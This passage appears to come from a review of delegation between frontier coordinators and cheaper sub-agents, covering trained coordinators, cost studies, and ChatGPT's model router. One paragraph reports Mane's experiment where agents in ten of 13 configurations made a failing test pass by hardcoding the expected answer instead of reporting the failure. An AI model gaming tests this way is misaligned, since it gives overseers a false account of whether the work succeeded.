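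A trained coordinator has to keep working as models and prices change, without frequent retraining. Su and colleagues therefore varied the available tools and their prices from one training task to the next. Their coordinator also gets a description of each model, written by another model that has seen its attempts at ten sample tasks. Adding a new model therefore takes ten trial runs and no further training.

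They then replaced the models it could call with ones it hadn't seen in training, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma 3:

| | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as coordinator | 16.4 | 54.8 | 44.8 | 81.3¢ |
| Qwen3-8B as coordinator, before training | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 37.9¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8¢ |

Scores on HLE and τ²-Bench fell and costs rose for all three coordinators, so the new set of models was probably worse value. Orchestrator-8B was still the best, and its lead over its untrained version grew on all three benchmarks. But training cut the cost by only 8% with the new models, compared with two thirds with familiar ones. The coordinator may have learned partly that particular models were good value. The search and code tools stayed the same, so the test didn't cover new tools.

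ToolOrchestra did much worse when Cui and colleagues ran it on their 13 benchmarks. It averaged about 44% at $0.81 per question, below even their own coordinator, Uno-Orchestra, before training. Researchers seldom tune a rival's system as carefully as their own, so this may understate what ToolOrchestra can do. Still, it is a reason to test a trained coordinator on one's own tasks before relying on results from benchmarks its developers chose. Cui and colleagues also grouped their benchmarks by how much the tasks differed from Uno-Orchestra's training tasks. The trained Uno-Orchestra led in all three groups, and its lead was largest on the most different tasks.

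Prices may be the hardest change to handle, because they change quickly. A coordinator that reads current prices in its prompt can adjust, but one that learned at fixed prices or uses a fixed α will keep making the old trade-off.

### Better estimates or better habits?

Some of the evidence suggests that trained coordinators succeed for a simpler reason than having learned to judge difficulty. Neither ToolOrchestra nor Uno-Orchestra measures that skill separately.

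Uno-Orchestra trains its coordinator with sub-agents labelled only "Worker 1", "Worker 2" and so on, and renumbers them for every task. When Cui and colleagues showed the coordinator the real names in an earlier version of the system, accuracy rose by less than a point in each subject area, but the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82. The names apparently led it to choose expensive models where cheaper ones would have done almost as well. Hiding them cut the cost by four fifths, even though it gave the coordinator no information about how hard a question was. ToolOrchestra's training likewise stopped its coordinator from sending nearly everything to one model.

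The changing numbers also limit what the coordinator could have learned. It can't remember that a certain worker is good at mathematics if that worker has a different number next time, unless something else identifies the worker, such as the methods it offers. It can still learn how to divide a task, which method suits a subtask, and what to do after a poor report. It can also learn when a question is simple enough for a single call, which Cui and colleagues consider the main reason for its low cost. That requires some sense of difficulty, but perhaps only a rough one.

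Difficulty-Aware Agentic Orchestration (DAAO), a 2025 system, explicitly estimates a query's difficulty using a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers. For each number, the network produces a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*, then draws a value *z* = *μ* + *σε*, where *ε* is random noise. The noise forces similar inputs to get similar values. DAAO turns these values into a difficulty score, plans more elaborate work for queries with higher scores, and then adjusts its estimates according to whether the work succeeded. It gives each query a single score before choosing a model, so the score can't show that a query is hard for one model and easy for another.

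A simple experiment would help show whether a trained coordinator succeeds by estimating which subtasks need stronger models or by using a good overall mix of models. Researchers could record how often the coordinator uses each model, then rerun the same plans with the same mix assigned to subtasks at random. If accuracy fell sharply, the coordinator must have been matching stronger models to the subtasks that needed them. If accuracy barely changed, the coordinator's success came from the mix, which an untrained coordinator could copy with a fixed rule.

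## Reports from working systems

Engineers who hand their own work to cheap agents have to get the agents working first, whereas researchers who run trials and benchmarks pick the tasks in advance and use sub-agents that already work. The engineers' reports show what went wrong and what the work cost, but they are poor evidence of how often delegation succeeds in general, because each covers one person's tasks, models and settings.

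Mane built a task that an agent could only complete honestly by reporting a failing test, and gave it to local models from one family in 13 configurations. In ten of them, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected answer into the code. A coordinator that lets a sub-agent both change the code and report the test results should be prepared for this. The result comes from one task and one family of models, so the rate can't be applied elsewhere.

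### A local model that writes the code

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, independent engineer Vaibhav Jain describes trying to get coding work out of open models from July to October 2026. Many of the failures he reports had little to do with a model's coding ability. In one session, the agent never received the name of its working folder, so it guessed file paths. In another, the software between Claude Code and the local model overwrote pieces of a tool call instead of joining them. A capability profile would have counted both failures against the model. Successes could also be misleading, as when a pilot run of delegation passed its tests but the log showed no delegation.

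Jain then had Claude Opus 5.5 delegate coding to local models with about 30 billion parameters. Opus briefed the worker model, checked its code and added it to the program. The result counted as working if it passed hidden tests. The first study used five small TypeScript tasks, three times each. Opus either worked alone, delegated the code to Qwen3-Coder as one package, or delegated it with the option of splitting it into several packages if the parts were independent. The second study used 15 new tasks, also three times each, with either Nemotron Cascade 2 or a differently compressed Qwen3-Coder as the worker.

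| | Passed | Frontier cost per session | Frontier cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: Opus alone | 15 of 15 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| Qwen, one package | 12 of 15 | $0.17 | $0.21 |
| Qwen, several packages allowed | 14 of 15 | $0.19 | $0.20 |
| Second study: Opus alone | 45 of 45 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Nemotron | 12 of 45 | $0.35 | $1.31 |
| Qwen | 0 of 45 | $0.36 | – |

A success with Nemotron cost 8.6 times as much as a success with Opus alone, because a delegated session cost 2.3 times as much and each success took 3.75 sessions on average. If Nemotron had succeeded every time at the same cost per session, delegating would still have cost 2.3 times as much.

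The first study shows more clearly that the overhead of delegating was a bigger problem than failures. On three of its five tasks, Qwen's code passed every time when Opus delegated the work as one package, yet delegating cost 16% to 31% more than Opus working alone. Under the break-even rule, the brief and the review cost more than the work itself, so delegating would not have saved money at any success rate.

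The likely reason is that Opus still has to read enough of the program to explain the change. It then reads the worker's code instead of writing its own, which replaces output at $20 per million tokens with input at $4 or more. For 2,000 tokens of code, this saves at most 3.2 cents, before subtracting the cost of the brief and the extra steps. Delegation was also slower in a separate pilot on one small task, where the worker's code was good but the job took 126 seconds instead of 27.

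A subscription limit stopped 16 sessions in the second study before any model ran. Jain had planned in writing to keep every scheduled session but replaced these with new ones and disclosed the change. Counting the 16 as failures gives 37 of 45 for Opus alone and 8 of 45 for Nemotron, which leaves the comparison much the same.

The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation. Nemotron passed five of the 15 tasks at least once, and three of those every time. Jain's 95% interval for its success rate across tasks is 3% to 50%.

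One person, Jain, ran both studies and keeps the records private, so nobody else can check them. AI assistants helped write the tasks and the hidden tests, and no copy of the first study's tests survives from before the runs. Jain is also developing infrastructure for self-hosted AI, which may have commercial uses. That would be a reason to favour the local models, so it doesn't explain a result that went against them.

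### Working code that a checker rejected

In the second study, the worker had one attempt and two minutes. It had to return its code as a single object in JSON, a strict data format. A program then checked the code's form, including whether each function's list of parameters matched the original. Opus received only code that passed these checks.

| What happened to the worker's code | Nemotron | Qwen |
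|---|---|---|
| Opus used it and it passed the hidden tests | 11 | 0 |
| Opus rewrote it and it passed | 1 | 0 |
| The checker rejected the parameters | 13 | 26 |
| The checker rejected the JSON | 4 | 13 |
| Opus rejected it after reading it | 8 | 5 |
| Time ran out or something interrupted the session | 8 | 1 |

Most of the rejected parameters differed from the original by one character. Programmers often mark a parameter that a function doesn't use yet with an underscore, as in "_entries". When the workers completed a function, they often dropped the underscore. The change usually doesn't affect the rest of the program, but the checker treated it as a changed parameter.

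Jain later ran the hidden tests on the 36 pieces of code that the checker had rejected only for missing underscores. Nineteen passed (12 of Qwen's 23 and 7 of Nemotron's 13), so the rejections carried almost no information about whether the code worked. Qwen's score of zero also does not measure its programming ability, since 39 of its 45 sessions ended at the checker.

Opus might still have rejected some of the 19. It rejected 13 of the pieces it did read, and Jain didn't run the hidden tests on those 13, so some of these rejections may also have been mistakes. The break-even rule doesn't account for such mistakes, which could have affected at least 19 of the 90 delegated sessions here.

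Delegation would have cost more than using Opus alone even with a relaxed underscore rule. If Opus had used all seven of Nemotron's extra pieces at no additional cost, each success would have cost $0.83, more than five times as much as with Opus alone.

### Why Delegent saved money and Jain's arrangement didn't

Gu and Lin also used Claude Code and small models, and cut frontier-model costs to about a third on long programming tasks. Their figure and Jain's both leave out the small model's cost, so that omission doesn't explain the difference between them.

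The strict output rules explain many of the failures in Jain's second study, but not the extra cost in the first, where delegation was more expensive even when it always worked. The effect of allowing only one attempt is harder to judge. The checker rejected 56 pieces of code in total, and a worker can easily follow an instruction to restore an underscore. The harness could have sent the checker's error straight back to the worker without Opus having to read anything. Jain proposes testing one such repair attempt but hasn't done so.

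Task length is a better explanation. Jain's tasks cost about 14 or 15 cents each on Opus. Opus's prices for input, cached input and output are double those of GPT-6.1 Sol, Delegent's usual coordinator, so the same tokens would have cost about 7 cents on Sol. On Sol, Delegent's set of shortest tasks cost 24 cents per task, and its set of longest tasks cost $2.11 per task. Delegent's savings also shrink when tasks are short and when Opus is the coordinator.

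Jain planned a larger job of writing twelve similar components, but the worker ran out of time. Opus's own version was also under 2,500 tokens, the minimum Jain had intended for a test of long code.

Task length probably isn't the whole explanation. On Delegent's shortest tasks, the frontier cost still typically fell to about 60%, while in Jain's first study it rose by 26% or 37% per session. The kind of work also differed. Delegent's sub-agents search the code so that the coordinator doesn't have to read all of it, while Jain's workers mainly did writing that Opus would otherwise have done.

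Cheap agents can still be worth using to write code under other conditions. Arya and Jain (2026; a different Jain) tested this in *Partial Routing* on ViBench, a benchmark of building whole web applications. GLM 5.2 was the lead agent and could delegate to MiniMax M3, whose list prices are about a quarter of GLM 5.2's. MiniMax M3 had the same tools as the lead and edited the same files.

To decide what the lead should delegate, they had both models build five applications alone. A language model sorted the steps into nine recurring subtasks, such as database design and page styling, and another judged each model's work. Each subtask then got a score:

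score = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × risk

The saving is the fraction of the subtask's cost that the worker would save. The risk is halfway between its average and its worst shortfall in quality, and δ is the weight on saving money. The resulting guidance tells the lead to delegate subtasks that score at least 0.15, keep those at −0.15 or below, and use its own judgement for the rest. With δ at 0.75, it told the lead to delegate six of the nine subtasks. In practice, the lead used a worker in only 19 of 30 test runs, and workers took about a quarter of the steps. Here are the average results on ten new applications, with the worker's cost included:

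| | Score (0–100) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 alone | 70.2 | $0.83 |
| GLM 5.2 alone, with the list of subtasks as a plan | 68.9 | $0.50 |
| With a worker, GLM 5.2 chooses what to delegate | 75.6 | $0.59 |
| With a worker and the guidance, δ = 0.75 | 78.5 | $0.67 |

Delegation raised the score and cost less than GLM 5.2 alone, but a plan without a worker cost even less, so the worker mostly improved quality. Preparing the guidance cost about $30, and at a saving of 16 cents per application, it takes about 190 applications to recover that. On a set of long command-line tasks, a GPT pair solved 61% instead of 54% at about the same cost. Its separate guidance was prepared in the same way from other tasks in that set. In a single run on ViBench, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93 alone and 88 with GPT-6 Luna as its worker, at 37% of the cost.

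*Scrouting* (Jaglan, 2026) describes a system in which a 7-billion-parameter model first searches the program and writes up its findings. The system runs the model's claims about how to reproduce the bug, deletes the false ones, and passes the rest of the findings to another model, which writes the fix. It solved 159 of 266 tasks, compared with 158 for the best single model, at about a fifth of the cost per solved task. Jain cites it as an example of a small model scouting for frontier models. But Jaglan found that always giving the findings to the cheapest of the fixing models worked just as well, so a relatively cheap model can write the fix if another model has found the right place in the code.

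Whether a sub-agent saves the coordinator from reading may therefore matter more than whether it finds code or writes it. A worker that can open files and run tests itself needs a shorter brief, and the coordinator can check its work from the test results and changed lines. Jain's workers received the relevant files as text, so somebody had to select them first.

Jain's data can't confirm this, because every delegated task in both studies was short and involved writing code. Separating the effect of task length from the effect of finding versus writing would require running Jain's arrangement on long tasks and having the same local models do short investigations. The existing data can be used to separate the cost of failures from the cost of briefing and reviewing, and to put a limit on how much the underscore rule mattered.

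### Letting the strong model choose

Many users don't measure task difficulty or model capability, and let the expensive model choose which model does each task. On 3 July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a tip from another developer, Jesse Vincent. Willison told Claude Fable to use its judgement to pick a less powerful model for each coding task and run that model as a sub-agent.

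Claude Code saved this as a note for later sessions, adding detail that Willison had not given. According to the note, Claude Sonnet should do substantial programming and the cheaper Claude Haiku should make trivial edits. The main model should keep design, auditing and other work that depends on judgement, and should review the code before saving it to the project's history.

Willison reported that he was getting a lot done and that "my Fable allowance is shrinking less quickly than before". He didn't measure the saving or compare the quality of the work, and his tasks may have changed from one day to the next. His report shows that the instruction is easy to give and that one experienced user was happy with the results.

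The note divides work in almost the opposite way from Delegent, where the expensive model makes the code changes. Mane also gives coding to cheap models, but only after a stronger one has specified the change. He calls such coding "labor" and decisions about what is correct "judgment". If nobody can write the acceptance check before a step runs, he counts the step as judgment and sends it to the frontier model. By this test, finding the cause of a bug is often judgment, although Delegent gives that task to a small model.

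Mane found that sorting work by kind worked better than sorting it by difficulty, but he gives no figures for the comparison. He warns that steps can be in the wrong category without anyone noticing. For example, updating one configuration file to match another looks mechanical, but if the two disagree, somebody has to decide which is right. He recommends recording each model's tokens, its cost and the share of its work that reviewers accept unchanged. A fall in that share can show that a model got worse after an update.

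Products differ in who picks the cheap model. In Claude Code, the coordinator can name a model each time it starts a sub-agent, as Willison instructs it to do in the note. Users can also put standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, as Gu and Lin did to tell their coordinator what to delegate.

OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies, offers a delegation tool that is still in testing. The developer picks the sub-agents' model in advance, and the coordinator decides only when to delegate and what to put in the brief. The sub-agent sees only the brief. It can use OpenRouter's own tools, such as web search, but it can't call functions from the developer's program or start further sub-agents. This makes the tool suitable for summarising or reformatting text that fits in a brief, but less suitable for work on a company's private files.

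OpenRouter's guide suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that a worker fifty times cheaper can cut costs by over 80% on the parts of a job that mostly involve writing. The guide also warns that every delegation adds cost and delay, and advises developers to log the models and tokens used and the total cost. It doesn't suggest recording whether the sub-agent's work was good, so a developer who followed the advice couldn't calculate a success rate.

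### ChatGPT's automatic router

The best-known automatic model selector is the router that OpenAI released with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI promised that users would no longer need to pick the "right" model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained it continuously on data that included users' preferences, measured correctness and when users switched models themselves.

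iAfrica reported that the router malfunctioned on launch day, which led some users to think that GPT-5 was worse than its predecessors. Since ChatGPT was choosing the model for them, a routing fault could easily look like a weak model. Within about a week, OpenAI restored manual control, with settings called Auto, Fast and Thinking. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

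In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing the router as a safety measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system could switch models for a single message if a conversation became sensitive or emotional. At first, the router sent messages that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. On 3 October, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that the fast model now handled these conversations equally well and that the router would send them there instead. A model update had made the earlier rule obsolete within weeks, and any coordinator with fixed rules about its sub-agents faces the same risk.

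OpenAI then withdrew automatic switching in stages:

- On 11 December 2025, it ended for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) gives OpenAI's reason as more control for users.
- On 17 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it became an option in a settings menu for paying users.
- On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired it for the Plus and Pro plans worldwide. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

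The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggests another reason for the first withdrawal, which is that most people don't want to wait minutes for an answer. If so, the router could have annoyed users even when it correctly identified their questions as hard.

The system card also mentioned a plan to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. ChatGPT has since moved in that direction. Since October 2026, most paid chats have used GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High, so users mainly choose how long one model reasons.

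OpenAI had far more feedback to train a router on than any academic team, but its announcements don't include figures for how often the router chose well or how much money it saved. The router's retirement therefore isn't evidence that difficulty is impossible to predict. It is also a poor guide to delegation between agents, because the router had to choose a model before any had answered, while a user waited, whereas a coordinator can check a cheap agent's work and redo it before anyone sees the result.
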